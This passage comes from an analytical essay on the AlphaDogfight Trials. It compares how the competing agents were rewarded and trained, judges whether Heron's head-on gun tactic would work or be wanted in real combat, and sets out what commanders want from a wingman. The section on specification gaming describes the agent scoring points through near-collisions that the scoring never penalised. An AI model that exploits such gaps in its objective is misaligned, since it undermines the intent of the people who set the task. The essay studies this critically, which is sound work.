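Pope and colleagues tested each version in 100 fights against each of three opponents: the first version of PHANG-MAN, the Conservative Shooter and the Aggressive Shooter. They scored each version by its wins minus its losses. The table shows the combined results of all 300 fights for five of the thirteen versions, with every fight that was neither won nor lost counted as a draw.

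| Version | What the selector's reward contained | Wins | Losses | Draws | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gun snaps, an angle term, deck | 157 | 105 | 38 | +52 |
| 9b | Gun snaps with shaping | 191 | 57 | 52 | +134 |
| 10 | Gun snaps only | 150 | 59 | 91 | +91 |
| 11a | Gun snaps, track angle, deck | 179 | 60 | 61 | +119 |
| 11b | As 11a, with one more day of training | 184 | 58 | 58 | +126 |

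Version 10, whose selector had no shaping, scored 43 points fewer than the best version and 28 fewer than 11a. Versions 9b, 10 and 11a lost nearly the same number of fights (57, 59 and 60), but version 10 won far fewer and drew more. The difference was largest against the Conservative Shooter, where version 10 won 38 fights out of 100 and 9b won 62. Without shaping, the agent seems to have been just as hard to beat but worse at turning a safe position into a win.

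The comparison was not controlled, which weakens it as evidence for shaping. Version 10 used a Control Zone policy trained for four weeks, and 9b used one trained for three. The engineers also list cutting off extreme values of the inputs and actions for 9b, but not for version 10. In version 11a, 40 per cent of fights began as the contest's did, against 25 per cent in version 10, and fewer began at random.

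If the fights were independent, luck alone would also typically shift a score over 300 fights by about 14 points, and the gap between two such scores by about 19. The 43-point gap is probably real, but the 28-point gap could be luck, as could the 18-point gap between 9b and version 9a, which had a day's less training and scored +116.

The deck penalty made little difference to the selector. Version 10, which had no deck penalty, went below the hard deck only three times in 300 fights, the same number as version 11b, which had one. All three lower policies had already learned to stay above the deck, so whichever one the selector chose was unlikely to fly into the ground.

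A more serious limitation is that Lockheed's engineers built all three opponents. Scores against them could not show how PHANG-MAN would do against an agent that kept its nose on target all the way in to 500 feet. The Aggressive Shooter was the closest to such an agent because it valued close-range hits the most, but it had also learned to dodge them. On this evidence 9b was the best PHANG-MAN, but nobody could have predicted from the scores how a PHANG-MAN would do against Heron.

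### Heron's league

A search of published sources turned up no formula for Heron's reward. The fullest description comes from Brett Darcey, the company's vice president, in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020). He called it a "very simple reward scheme" that was effectively the agent's track angle and distance to its target, with some other things built on those. He did not give the weights, list the other things, or say whether the agent was penalised for being hit.

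Heron may not have used a single reward. The company trained a league of agents that fought one another, in the style of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. Ben Bell, the lead developer, said that the agents had different reward structures, ways of controlling the aircraft and neural networks. Heron's entry, Falco, had trained against 102 of these agents. Tech Monitor quoted Bell as crediting this variety with making Falco robust enough to beat any opponent, including the human pilot.

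Darcey described how Heron thought the head-on attack had emerged. The agents in the league all became so good at ordinary dogfighting that none could easily get a steady shot at another, and many fights ended in draws. The agents with high win rates were the ones that opened with a head-on shot and then looked for chances to take another. "We never told it to shoot on the merge like that," he said. His account is an informed reconstruction rather than a measurement.

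It is plausible, though, and the reward he described helps to explain it. An agent flying straight at its opponent has a track angle of zero and is closing the distance as fast as it can, so a reward for aim and closeness favours the approach at every step. The agent would earn even more reward by sitting close behind the opponent, because it could stay there for much longer than the two seconds or so of a head-on pass. Once every agent in the league knew how to protect its tail, that option was mostly gone, which left the head-on pass. But Darcey said that when Lockheed's agent or Banger declined the head-on merge, Falco was able to get behind them and shoot from there.

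The league added a second objective to the reward. Heron judged its agents by how often they won, and, as Darcey put it, "we picked the winners". This selection would have favoured agents suited to the contest's rules even if no agent's reward had mentioned them. A tactic that worked well under the damage formula would survive and spread through the league, whether or not any engineer had thought of it. This also explains how Heron could use a simple reward, which only had to make the agents competent enough for competition between them to improve them further.

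Lockheed's engineers also picked their best versions by results, but from thirteen candidates that shared most of their design, while Heron had about a hundred that were built to differ from one another.

Heron first used Soft Actor-Critic, as Lockheed did, but its agents stopped improving. After many experiments, the engineers decided that the algorithm was at fault, and in February or March 2020 they restarted training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. The final agent took about five weeks to train.

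Published figures for how much Falco practised differ. Darcey said that it had 31 years of flight time. His interviewer recalled a figure of four billion steps from Heron's online question-and-answer session, and Aviation Week reported at least four billion training examples. Darcey thought each step was a tenth of a second, in which case four billion steps would be less than 13 years, and 31 years would take about ten billion steps. Aviation Week's "billions of dogfights" cannot be right, because 31 years is less than a billion seconds. A few million full-length fights, or a larger number of short ones, is more likely.

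Heron's engineers put much of their effort into how the agent handled the aircraft. Darcey said they wanted expert handling before they taught the agents to recognise opportunities, because an agent that knows what to do but cannot do it is of little use. Falco's control rate of about ten changes a second was part of this. Bell called the smooth control scheme Heron's main advantage and the league its second. Neither described a reward for smoothness, so the smoothness may have come entirely from the slower control rate.

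For the final, Heron also worked on keeping its agent, Falco, above the hard deck, the minimum altitude allowed. Banger tested this in his fifth fight by taking the combat down towards the hard deck, and Falco stayed above it. There is no record of whether Heron achieved this with a heavier penalty, with more practice at low altitude or by dropping the agents that crashed. Lockheed used the first two methods, or something close to them.

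The four-month delay caused by the pandemic also changed the competition. Darcey believed that his company, Heron, would have won easily in April 2020, but he was not sure it would have won in early summer, by which time the other semi-finalists had worked out what Heron already knew. He said the agent that flew in August was significantly more capable than the one that would have flown in April.

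### Pilots' advice, and APL's alternative

Other teams relied more on what pilots told them. Darcey told Janes that Heron had used reinforcement learning for everything from the controls to the tactics, while some rivals had built expert systems (sets of hand-written rules) and others had combined the two in layers.

Aurora Flight Sciences tried most of these approaches. Hussain, Gaudio and colleagues (2021), in their slides *The intersection between Machine Learning & Guidance, Navigation, and Controls (GNC)*, list a rule-based system with objectives designed by pilots, an agent that began by imitating earlier ones, a population of agents trained by self-play, and finally a layered agent whose master policy chose among four others, named Snapper, Tracker, Gross Acquisition and Fine Acquisition. Aurora's basic agent learned from "handcrafted rewards", but the slides give no formulas for them.

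Aurora also used a curriculum with five levels. At the easiest level the agent started directly behind its opponent. It then moved on to other attacking positions, neutral starts and defensive ones, and at the hardest level it started with the opponent directly on its tail. This order follows the pilots' view that a fighter's advantage depends on how far it is behind the other aircraft. Under the contest's formula, though, even a neutral start gave the agent a chance to shoot.

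The Georgia Tech Research Institute's team interviewed fighter pilots, translated their experience into equations and rewarded its agent for certain behaviours (GTRI, 2020). The pilots had said that the critical thing in a dogfight was to get behind the opponent and stay there. The team finished sixth. Heron won by facing its opponents and shooting, which GTRI describes as a difficult manoeuvre that fighter pilots do not typically use. Eric Squires, one of the GTRI project's leads, was impressed that Heron's agent had learned this by itself.

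Eight teams are too few to show that the pilots' advice held the other teams back, since the teams also differed in algorithms, computing power and staff. Lockheed also came second with a policy that retired pilots had helped to design. But advice about getting behind an opponent is meant for real aircraft with real guns, and the contest did not reward an agent for following it unless it led to damage.

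The APL engineers who ran the contest rewarded their own agents with the true score at the end of each fight, and used self-play and a curriculum instead of reward shaping. DeMay and colleagues describe a system that rated every stored agent with Elo, the chess method for estimating players' relative strength from their results, and used the ratings to match the agent in training with opponents of similar skill. Whenever the newest agent won often enough to be saved, the curriculum also moved one step closer to the full contest.

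They argued that a well-designed curriculum can remove the need for shaping. Aurora's slides, however, list more reward tuning and more work on the environment among the drawbacks of a curriculum. Both can be true, because Aurora kept its handcrafted rewards while the tasks changed and had to make them work at each level, while APL could use the same final score throughout. But a curriculum still depends on expert advice, because somebody has to decide what an easy fight looks like and which harder one should follow. Lockheed's shooters show how much these choices can matter, because they practised only fights that began with a gun already on target.

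APL's warning that shaping tends to encourage unintended behaviour fits PHANG-MAN fairly well. Most of the shaped versions won more practice fights than the unshaped one, but the finished agent tended to turn away from exchanges it might have won, which its designers had not wanted and could explain only afterwards. One kind of shaping provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but a reward given at every step for being in a good position lacks that guarantee, because the agent can keep collecting it without ever finishing the fight.

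## Would the winning tactic work, and be wanted, in real combat?

Heron's agent won largely by flying straight at its opponents and shooting them from the front. American fighter pilots aren't allowed to do this to one another in training. The agent may have found an advantage that pilots had missed, or its tactic may carry a danger that the simulation didn't include.

### The rules that the simulation left out

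Under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022), two aircraft in practice combat must normally stay at least 500 feet apart, or 1,000 feet at night, in poor weather and for some student pilots. An attacker inside 9,000 feet must also stop any gun attack from within 45 degrees of the target's nose, an area pilots call the forward quarter. The Trials counted gun damage only inside 3,000 feet, so this rule would have barred every forward-quarter shot that did damage in the contest.

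This manual replaced a July 2020 edition, which was in force when Banger fought Heron's agent. The two limits were probably the same in that edition, because Aviation Week's report on the match gave the same figures.

The Navy's rules are much the same. *Air Combat Maneuvering*, a Navy training text for the T-45C jet trainer, requires a 500-foot "bubble" around each aircraft and prohibits head-on gun attacks. The October 2023 *NATOPS Briefing Guide* from VT-6, a Navy training squadron, bans gun attacks from the side as well as head-on. The squadron's students must break off every gun attack at 1,000 feet so that they clear the target by 500 feet.

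The U.S. Air Force also limits manoeuvring by altitude, allowing it without restriction only above 5,000 feet. Below that, if neither aircraft is clearly defending, pilots must end the fight once either has turned through 180 degrees after the merge. Commander Colin Price, the Navy squadron commander who assessed the match for The War Zone, says the hard deck in Navy practice is usually 5,000 feet too. The Trials allowed fighting down to 1,000 feet. Banger took his fifth fight below 5,000 feet, where Price describes a long turning contest at 9 G.

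Price explains that forward-quarter shots are banned because two aircraft that point at each other to use their guns may well collide. Navy instructors tell students in *Air Combat Maneuvering* that the rules developed over a long period from common sense and from pilots' serious and sometimes tragic mistakes. Many of the rules allow for people failing to see each other. Air Force crews must assume that an adversary has not seen them and may do something unpredictable. When two aircraft meet head-on, each normally clears to its right, which works only if both pilots know the convention.

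Heron's agent had no such conventions. Javorsek, the officer in charge of ACE, told Aviation Week that both aircraft in the match "were violating routinely" the limits on distance and angle, though one aircraft can bring the two within 500 feet of each other on its own. Banger's breaches were probably of the distance rule and not the gun rule, because Price counted no valid use of the gun by Banger.

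### Safety, habit and tactics

The ban on head-on gun attacks is a safety measure for practice that lapses in war, so it isn't a verdict on the tactic. Navy instructors make this point in *Air Combat Maneuvering*, warning students that a pilot who keeps 500 feet away on a head-on pass, against an enemy whose weapons work from the front, may be flying into the space where those weapons are effective. They advise students to learn as much as they can about whom they will be fighting. This advice concerns how closely to pass an enemy and doesn't recommend shooting head-on, but it shows that the Navy expects its pilots to drop the 500-foot rule when it no longer helps them.

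When training rules no longer apply, pilots can't immediately drop the habits they formed under them. Banger told Aviation Week that training rules had made him uncomfortable "pulling my aircraft into position where I might run into something else", and that the agent would exploit this. Price likewise observes that Navy pilots can't train for forward-quarter gunshots, so most don't have the tactic among their combat habits as they approach a merge. On this account, Banger lost partly because the agent did something he had spent more than 2,000 hours avoiding. Pilots could reduce that disadvantage by practising the shot, and the defence against it, in simulators, where collisions are harmless.

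Practice can also give pilots a false idea of who won. Price explains that, to make the most of a training flight, Navy crews often keep fighting after the first shots, down to the hard deck, until there is an obvious winner. A crew may come back pleased with its gun footage, then find on the recording that the other side had hit it with a missile shot much earlier. Price says the aim at a merge is always to shoot first, which Heron's agent did.

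But Price also thinks that even if the Navy lifted its ban, the head-on gunshot would be a poor one for a human, with a low probability of hitting and only about three seconds to take it.

### What the 500-foot rule would have cost

The 500-foot rule would have made the tactic nearly worthless in the Trials, even without the ban on shooting from the front. A shooter has to turn away early to miss an oncoming aircraft by 500 feet, and it stops doing damage as soon as its nose leaves the target.

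The table gives rough figures for a head-on pass at a closing speed of 1,500 feet per second, using the contest's damage formula. It assumes the shooter aims perfectly until it breaks off and aircraft reach 9 G instantly. Real aircraft take a moment to build up to 9 G, so they would have to turn away sooner.

| Gap when the aircraft pass | Who turns away | Range at which the turn must begin | Damage done first |
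|---|---|---|---|
| 500 feet | Shooter only | about 2,790 feet | less than 0.01 |
| 500 feet | Both | about 1,970 feet | 0.14 |
| 100 feet | Shooter only | about 1,250 feet | 0.41 |
| 100 feet | Both | about 880 feet | 0.60 |
| No gap required | Neither | none | 0.83 |

The Air Force requires pilots to assume that the other crew has not seen the danger, so a pilot has to plan on being the only one to turn. A pass that respects the bubble then does almost no damage. VT-6's rule of breaking off at 1,000 feet works for an attack from behind, where the attacker closes slowly. In a head-on attack, it would leave the shooter two-thirds of a second to turn, and a 9 G turn would open a gap of only about 64 feet in that time.

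In war, a commander might accept a 100-foot gap if it meant destroying an enemy fighter. At that distance the shooter would still do half to three-quarters of the damage of a perfect pass. Avoiding a collision in real combat therefore only weakens the tactic, while the practice rule would have nearly eliminated it.

### Would the shot work outside the simulation?

DARPA did not claim that the winning tactic would work in real combat. *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here's who won* (Pressman, 2020) quotes Javorsek as saying that the result came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers" and that pilots never trust anything that rests on simulation alone.

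The biggest caveat is that the agent had perfect information, with no error or delay. The gun cone was only 26 feet from centre to edge at a range of 1,500 feet. An opponent that starts a 9 G turn moves 36 feet off its old path in half a second, so an agent working from information half a second old could miss. Price writes that combining a real aircraft's sensor data to give the agent comparable information would be a substantial undertaking. Hunt, in *Welcome to the future of air combat*, an article published by the Royal Aeronautical Society, quotes the pilots' saying "lose sight, lose the fight" and similarly objects that an agent in a real aircraft would not have an all-round, high-quality view of its opponent.

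Pope and colleagues at Lockheed found that the same agent, starting from the same position, could win on one type of graphics processor and lose on another. They suspected that the processors rounded numbers differently. The differences were about one part in a million, but they compounded as the agent made fifty decisions a second. To deal with this, the engineers kept only six decimal places of the agent's inputs and two of its actions.

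This shows that many fights were finely balanced, and real sensor errors would be thousands of times larger than the rounding. It doesn't prove that the agent would lose more often with real sensors, because tiny changes can change the outcome of fights in either direction and leave the overall record about the same. Lockheed's engineers listed imperfect and partial information among the things to add to their simulation before they tried the agent on real aircraft.

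The gun was also simpler than a real one. Pressman describes it as essentially a laser beam, which needs no lead. Lead is how far ahead of a target a pilot must aim so that the shells and the aircraft arrive together. Shells leave the F-16's cannon at about 3,400 feet per second, so on a head-on pass at 1,500 feet per second they would reach an aircraft 1,500 feet away in 0.3 seconds. An opponent pulling 9 G could move about 14 feet in that time. This error is modest, and software that can hold an aircraft's nose within one degree of a target could probably learn to calculate lead too, so the simplified gun is a weaker objection than the missing sensor errors.

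The simulation also left out the danger from wreckage, because the fight ended when one aircraft destroyed the other. In real combat, the wreckage of an aircraft shot down from 600 feet away on a head-on pass would keep coming and reach the attacker 0.4 seconds later.

Some of the unrealistic conditions helped Banger. He sat in a chair and felt none of the physical effects of hard turning, which Price calls extremely taxing at 9 G. Price once held 9 G for about 30 seconds in a centrifuge, then went home and took a nap. Besides the icon that pointed towards his opponent, Banger's display gave him the distance to it and the angle from his nose to it. He could also learn from one fight to the next, which the rules did not allow the agents to do, but this advantage was probably small because the whole match took about ten minutes. But he had to fly with replica controls and a virtual-reality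 headset, and nobody measured whether these hindered him more than the absence of G-forces helped him.

Price's count of 15 valid uses of the gun to none comes from fights against Banger, who was not used to shooting from the front, so it is limited evidence for Price's suggestion that the agent could attack without being hit. Heron's agent usually finished with very little health when it fought Lockheed's, which did shoot back head-on. An enemy air force that trained its pilots to take that shot, or sent up agents of its own, would make the exchange as dangerous for the attacker as Lockheed's agent did. In real combat, an aircraft that had taken that much damage might not get home.

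An enemy could also prepare for the tactic. Hunt warns that opponents will work out how an AI system perceives the world and adjust their own technology or methods. Heron's agent turned towards its enemy and flew at it whatever their starting positions, which would make it easy to predict. By the last of his five fights, Banger had at least found a way to survive longer.

Hunt's other main criticism is that the agent optimised only for the next five to ten seconds. He considers this "horrendously dangerous" in real air combat, where there are several aircraft, different weapons and threats at many ranges. He gives no source for the figure and seems to have judged it from watching the fights. It is plausible, though, because an agent that makes ten decisions a second with a discount factor of 0.99, the value Lockheed used, gives most of its weight to rewards in the next ten seconds. Heron's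 agent made decisions at that rate, but Heron did not publish the agent's discount factor.

Hunt contrasts this with how Banger flew. Banger tried to control the encounter and mostly avoided unlikely shots that would have used up energy, the speed and height a pilot can trade for turning. The agent took almost any chance it got. In a fight between two aircraft, losing energy on a successful shot doesn't matter, because no enemy is left to take advantage of it. But if a second enemy is nearby, the winner might be left slow, low and easy to hit.

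Modern fighters also carry missiles, which they can fire at an approaching enemy from well outside gun range, so both sides would normally have a chance to shoot before a head-on gun pass. Price notes that pilots still learn to fight at close range because missiles don't always guide or explode properly. The gun would be a fallback, and the agents in the Trials had no experience of the fight that comes before it.

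The case for the agent is stronger if it does not depend on the head-on shot. Price was impressed by how accurately it aimed from the front, but also by how efficiently it used energy and how long it could hold a hard turn. He expected an AI pilot to almost never waste speed or altitude, which even proficient pilots have to spend some of their attention on. Banger said between rounds, on the event's broadcast, that the standard moves of fighter pilots were not working. In Pressman's example, Banger tried to get out of the way when the agent flew straight at him, but it twisted round behind him more easily than a human pilot could. An agent that couldn't shoot from the front might therefore have beaten him as well, but this is a guess because the Trials included no fights under the training rules.

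### Who would want it?

Banger told Aviation Week that, with an autonomous aircraft beside him and a single enemy in front, he "would love to have it take that high-aspect gunshot on the enemy". He also said that, after that day, he would lack integrity if he claimed not to trust the agent's fine control.

He was talking about real combat, where the training rules would not apply. He also assumed a single enemy, as in the Trials, and nobody aboard the aircraft taking the risk.

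The last condition greatly changes the calculation. Let V be the value of destroying the enemy aircraft and C the cost of losing one's own. If a fight is certain to end with one of the two aircraft destroyed, attacking is better than staying out when the chance of winning is greater than C/(C + V). When C is four times V, as in the case worked out earlier for the contest, the attacker needs a better than 80 per cent chance. An uncrewed aircraft worth a quarter as much as the fighter it is attacking needs only a better than 20 per cent chance. Even if the two collided and both were destroyed, the owner of the cheaper aircraft would lose less than the enemy. The tactic could therefore be sensible for an expendable aircraft, though it is reckless for a crewed F-16.

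Hunt reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. He thinks software like Heron's would be very useful for a drone or a missile, especially one that has a limited task and doesn't need to survive. But he doubts it would suit a salvo of missiles, and he believes a swarm of aircraft on a complex task would need "pretty much the opposite approach". The agent prioritised winning its own fight, while a group needs members that will give up a good shot for the sake of the mission.

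Lockheed's PHANG-MAN was careful compared with Heron's agent, but it would have broken the same training rules. Against Heron's agent it broke off at about 800 feet. At a closing speed of 1,500 feet per second, two aircraft that both turned away at 9 G from that range would pass about 80 feet apart. PHANG-MAN also shot at a human pilot from head on and from the side. Lockheed's engineers recommended it as a more cautious agent for situations where self-preservation comes first, but they did so while explaining why they had finished second.

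Even a commander who wanted an agent to take the head-on shot in war would need it to fight without that shot in peacetime. Pilots have to practise with the aircraft that will fight beside them, and they can't do that safely if those aircraft fly straight at them. Human pilots know that the rules hold in training and that some of them don't apply in combat. An agent's designers have to teach it that distinction, and the agents in the Trials were trained in a simulation where the rules never applied. ACE had to deal with this problem when its agents began flying near crewed aircraft.

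Banger also hoped for a wingman that had learned his assumptions so well that it could nearly always predict what he was about to do. Heron's agent had learned to beat a league of 102 other agents, but its training never involved working with anyone.

### Was it specification gaming?

Specification gaming means scoring well on a stated objective in a way its designers did not want. The term fits some behaviours of Heron's agent better than others.

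Heron's agent arguably gamed the contest. DARPA wanted agents that could learn the basic manoeuvres and earn pilots' trust, and the contest's score was a stand-in for that kind of skill. The agent raised its score by exploiting what the score left out, chiefly the risk of a collision and the damage to the winner. A pilot who flew that way in training would break the rules on nearly every pass. As the table shows, most of the reward for the tactic would have disappeared if the organisers had enforced the 500-foot rule.

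On the other hand, the agent arguably did what DARPA had asked for in its call for proposals, which was to defeat a simulated opponent. The organisers wrote a damage formula that ignored the direction of the attack, and the agent exploited no bug and broke no rules. Its tactic is physically possible in a real aircraft, and an experienced pilot said that he would like to use it. The organisers didn't object. Javorsek said that he would count the event a success if it had persuaded even a couple of pilots that the agent looked "intelligent and creative", since this was a first step towards trusting it.

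Whether the tactic was wanted depends largely on whose wishes count. Heron's engineers wanted to win, and they kept the agents that won. From their point of view, the agents were not gaming the objective, even though nobody had told them to shoot at the merge. DARPA wanted respect from pilots and got some. No commander set the objective, but one with a crewed F-16 and several enemies to deal with would have wanted something else.

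The head-on shot itself seems to be a correct solution to the problem the organisers set. It would still score well under the contest's formula if the agent had to leave a 100-foot gap, and it has a plausible use in war. But in the last few hundred feet of the pass, according to the Center for Public Integrity, the agent would come within 100 feet of a collision before turning away, and it scored damage by doing so only because collisions carried no penalty. Nobody would want an aircraft they hoped to use again to do that, or to win with almost no health left. In both cases the agent was gaming the score in the ordinary sense, by collecting points for behaviour that the score failed to penalise, although the organisers were responsible for the omission.

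This distinction affects how the designers would correct the agent. If the whole tactic were a mistake, they could ban shots from the front, as the training rules do, but the agent would lose an attack that a commander might one day need. If only the near-collisions and the disregard for damage were mistakes, they could penalise those and let further training determine how much of the tactic was still worth using.

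### What 5–0 shows about a reward

Heron's reward may not explain its 5–0 win, because Lockheed's agent had the same score against a graduate of the same Air Force instructor course. Lockheed's rewards were more elaborate than Heron's, and some of them discouraged flying head-on.

A 5–0 score is the highest possible in a five-fight match, so it can't separate a very good agent from a fairly good one. If the fights were independent, an agent with an 87 per cent chance of winning each would score 5–0 half the time, and one with a 55 per cent chance would do so about one time in twenty. Price's count of gun shots suggests that the real gap was much wider than 55 to 45, but it doesn't show which reward was better. Heron's agent won 16–4 when the two agents met, but that result reflects differences in control rate, learning algorithm and training opponents as well as in the rewards.

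Both agents had perfect information and a gun that worked like a beam, and nothing penalised either one for coming too close. Each faced a human pilot whose habits came from flying under rules that the simulation didn't enforce. These shared conditions are more likely to explain the identical scores than anything in the reward functions.

The matching scores do suggest that a commander who preferred PHANG-MAN's greater caution would have done just as well against that kind of opponent. They don't show how much more cautious an agent could be and still win, because PHANG-MAN won partly with head-on shots. A match under the training rules would have been more informative. Lockheed had trained its Control Zone policy to win from behind, and Heron's vice president said that Falco could do the same when an opponent refused the head-on pass, but neither company had to rely on that ability against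 a human.

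## What do commanders want from a wingman?

A flight lead gives a wingman several jobs at once, and destroying aircraft usually isn't the first of them. In *How to be a great wingman*, Vicars (2015) lists his tasks as an F-16 wingman in order of priority: keep the flight lead in sight, fly in the position the lead has set, shoot down what the lead says to shoot down, and put his bombs on target. Agents in the AlphaDogfight Trials had only to destroy their opponent, and Heron's agent had trained only for that, with one possible target and no lead to follow.

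Air Force manuals, the Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons and DARPA's plans for ACE contain at least eight wishes for how a wingman should behave. The rules of engagement in the table are a commander's orders on when and against whom forces may fire.

| Wish | What the wingman does in the air |
|---|---|
| Carry out the lead's plan | Holds the agreed position and attacks only what the lead has assigned or cleared |
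| Protect the lead | Watches the sky behind the lead and deals with whatever threatens it |
| Avoid hitting friends | Stays out of the lead's path and keeps friendly aircraft out of the line of fire |
| Keep to the rules of engagement | Holds fire, however good the shot, unless the rules allow it |
| Be predictable | Does what the lead expects and reports anything that changes |
| Survive, or be spent, as ordered | Takes as much risk as the commander accepts, and no more |
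| Save fuel and weapons | Keeps enough for the rest of the mission and the flight home |
| Know when to leave a fight | Breaks off while there is still a way out, and brings the lead along |

### How much a lead leaves to the wingman

Under mission command, the U.S. Air Force's approach to giving orders, commanders decide what subordinates should achieve and why, and subordinates work out how (*Air Force Doctrine Publication 1-1, Mission Command*, 2023). A statement of commander's intent should leave out anything subordinates can work out for themselves, so a commander with able and trusted people can say very little.

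In one of the Air Force's examples, Lieutenant Colonel Brad Webb was on the US east coast with seven special-operations helicopters on 11 September 2001. For the next seven days, he and his crews acted on the order "go help Americans", supporting rescue and medical teams at the World Trade Center and the Pentagon, often in dust that grounded police and civilian helicopters. Webb could act on so short an order because he already knew what his helicopters could do and roughly which risks his superiors would accept. An agent trained in a simulator lacks this knowledge unless someone builds it into the training.

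The Air Force wants airmen to take initiative when their orders no longer fit the situation, or when an unforeseen threat or opportunity appears, but they may not accept more risk than their commander allows. Commanders may also keep decisions to themselves when subordinates lack the ability or information to make them. A commander could reasonably count a new AI wingman among those subordinates.

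Human wingmen get much less freedom than Webb had. In the U.S. Air Force's *F-16 Combat Aircraft Fundamentals* (1996), an older handbook for pilots of the aircraft the Trials simulated, wingmen hold their assigned position until the lead orders or approves a change. They attack as agreed before the flight or when the lead tells them to. A lead can also give permission in advance, for instance to shoot any confirmed target within 45 degrees of the wingman's nose and 5,000 feet of its altitude. The Air Force describes this permission as rather restrictive, but it lets the wingman deal with threats without leaving the formation. Heron's agent turned towards its enemy at once from every starting position, so it would have left the formation.

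### Two fighters and one enemy

The U.S. Air Force's *Employment Fundamentals T-38C/Introduction to Fighter Fundamentals (IFF)* (2009) teaches new fighter pilots to think of mutual support as a contract between the members of a flight. When two fighters meet one enemy, the "engaged" fighter fights it, and the "support" fighter's main duty is to stay out of the engaged fighter's way. The support fighter must keep its partner in sight throughout, even if that spoils its own manoeuvring against the enemy. Its next priorities are to take shots of opportunity, and then to watch for other enemies and for chances to leave.

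The pilots settle these roles by radio. A wingman who wants to fight calls "engaged", but this is only a request until the lead answers "press". If the lead answers "negative", the roles stay as they are. The Air Force advises against asking an engaged fighter to give up a good attacking position for the sake of a fleeting missile shot. Ben Bell said Heron's agent would take a 51 per cent chance of a kill at the merge, whereas a wingman with the same chance would be expected to ask first.

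A wingman is expected to follow the lead's plan but also to speak up. In its F-16 handbook, the U.S. Air Force says one of the wingman's duties is to call the lead off an attack if a more serious threat appears.

The handbook also describes a use for head-on attacks. Two fighters, three to four miles apart, approach an enemy so that they can trap it between them. The fighter that meets the enemy head-on takes the supporting role. It tries for a shot from the front, then passes as close to the enemy as it can, keeping the enemy between itself and its partner. This should force the enemy to turn its underside towards the partner, who attacks. The Air Force doesn't specify the weapon for the frontal shot, but a missile seems more likely than the gun. Even if that shot misses, the pass is useful because it gives the partner a better one. The contest gave agents no credit for setting up another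 aircraft's shot.

### Friends, rules and the way home

Before the support fighter fires a missile, it must check that its partner is out of the way and will stay there. The U.S. Air Force's T-38C manual requires the other fighter to remain outside a 10-degree field of view for the whole flight of a heat-seeking missile. The manual's rule of thumb for flight time is six seconds per nautical mile for a shot from behind the target, four from the side and two from head-on. A missile fired from two nautical miles behind therefore flies for about 12 seconds, in which a partner flying at 750 feet per second covers 9,000 feet. The wingman has to know roughly where the lead is going, and the lead has to be able to rely on the wingman knowing it.

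Even this rule can be relaxed if an enemy is about to shoot down the engaged fighter. The support fighter may then accept a much smaller margin, though its pilot remains responsible for where the missile goes. The pilot must both protect the lead and avoid hitting it, and has to judge which danger is greater at that moment.

The rules of engagement also constrain a wingman. The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy research organisation, quotes the 2012 edition of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, which defines an "unintended engagement" as damage to people or objects that the operators did not intend to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and commander's intent permit. A shot could therefore comply with the rules of engagement and still count as a failure because it did more damage than the commander wanted.

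For a crewed wingman, getting home is part of the task. The U.S. Air Force's F-16 handbook tells pilots that their top priorities include never hitting anything in the air, never running out of fuel and never letting an enemy's fire hit the aircraft. It says a pilot who doesn't bring the aircraft back has failed a major part of the mission. By this standard, many of Heron's narrow wins over Lockheed's agent were poor.

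Pilots also rehearse when to leave a fight. The handbook suggests imagining reaching "joker" fuel, a warning level set before the flight, then taking a quick shot, breaking away, releasing flares to distract the enemy, running, and looking for the lead. Two fighters should leave together and in sight of each other, because a lone fighter has nobody watching behind it. The Trials' agents had no reason to stop fighting while the opponent was still flying.

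### Where the wishes pull apart

A wingman that is predictable to its lead may also be predictable to the enemy. The U.S. Air Force gives an example from the Vietnam War in its mission command doctrine. Planners in Nebraska sent B-52 bombers to attack Hanoi from the same direction and altitude on successive raids, and had them leave by the same routes. They also forbade defensive manoeuvres on the bomb runs. The crews followed these orders even though they knew the orders contributed to their losses, and North Vietnamese defences shot down or damaged 24 of the bombers.

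Learned policies can have the same weakness. *Ready, Fire, Aim*, a 2025 article by Browne, Harp and two other Air Force officers writing as test pilots, cites KataGo, a program that plays Go at a superhuman level. Amateurs won more than 97 per cent of their games against it by using strategies that exploited its inflexibility. But a lead needs a wingman whose behaviour follows from their agreed plan, which the enemy hasn't heard, rather than one that always does the same thing.

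Waiting for permission can also make a wingman act too late. In March 1994, French troops near the Bosnian town of Bihac came under artillery fire, and two NATO attack aircraft arrived within minutes of the request for help. The United Nations official whose approval they needed took several hours to give it, and by then bad weather and other problems had forced the pilots to cancel the mission. In a head-on pass lasting 1.67 seconds, even a quick radio exchange would take too long, so the lead has to decide in advance which shots the wingman may take and how close it may go.

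Commanders' priorities for a wingman vary by mission. The U.S. Air Force tells them to weigh each risk against its possible benefit, since even a small risk may be unacceptable if the benefit is doubtful, while an extreme one may be acceptable for a vital objective.

### A tanker and a head-on shot

Suppose two fighters are escorting a tanker, a large aircraft that refuels others in flight. An enemy fighter appears 20 nautical miles away, and the wingman could turn and meet it head-on. If both fly at 750 feet per second, they meet after about 80 seconds, some 10 nautical miles from the tanker, and the wingman needs another 80 seconds to come back, not counting the turns, the tanker's movement or the fight itself. In those 160 seconds, a second enemy fighter could fly 20 nautical miles and reach the tanker while only the lead was guarding it.

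If the commander's intent is to get the tanker home, the wingman should stay with the tanker unless the enemy threatens it, and frightening the enemy off would be as good as shooting it down. If the commander mainly wants to destroy enemy fighters, the lead might take both escorts out to trap this fighter between them, with the wingman making the head-on pass. In a tense peace, under rules that forbid firing first, the wingman should place itself between the enemy and the tanker and hold its fire. If the commander needs every aircraft for a larger operation the next day, all three should turn away early.

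With an uncrewed wingman, commanders could require only the lead and the tanker to get home. A head-on pass that the wingman probably won't survive could then be the right choice, although a wingman lost fighting the first enemy can't protect anyone from the next.

The formula in the previous section, which compared the value V of destroying the enemy with the cost C of losing one's own aircraft, can be extended to include the tanker. Let T be the tanker's value and q the change in its chance of being lost when the wingman leaves. If the fight is certain to destroy one of the two fighters, and the wingman wins with probability p, attacking gains

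pV − (1 − p)C − qT

compared with staying. It is the better choice when p is greater than (C + qT)/(C + V). The table gives the chance of winning that the wingman needs if the tanker is worth five times as much as the enemy fighter. These values are only illustrations.

| If the wingman leaves, the tanker's risk of loss | Crewed wingman (C = 4V) | Cheap uncrewed wingman (C = V/4) |
|---|---|---|
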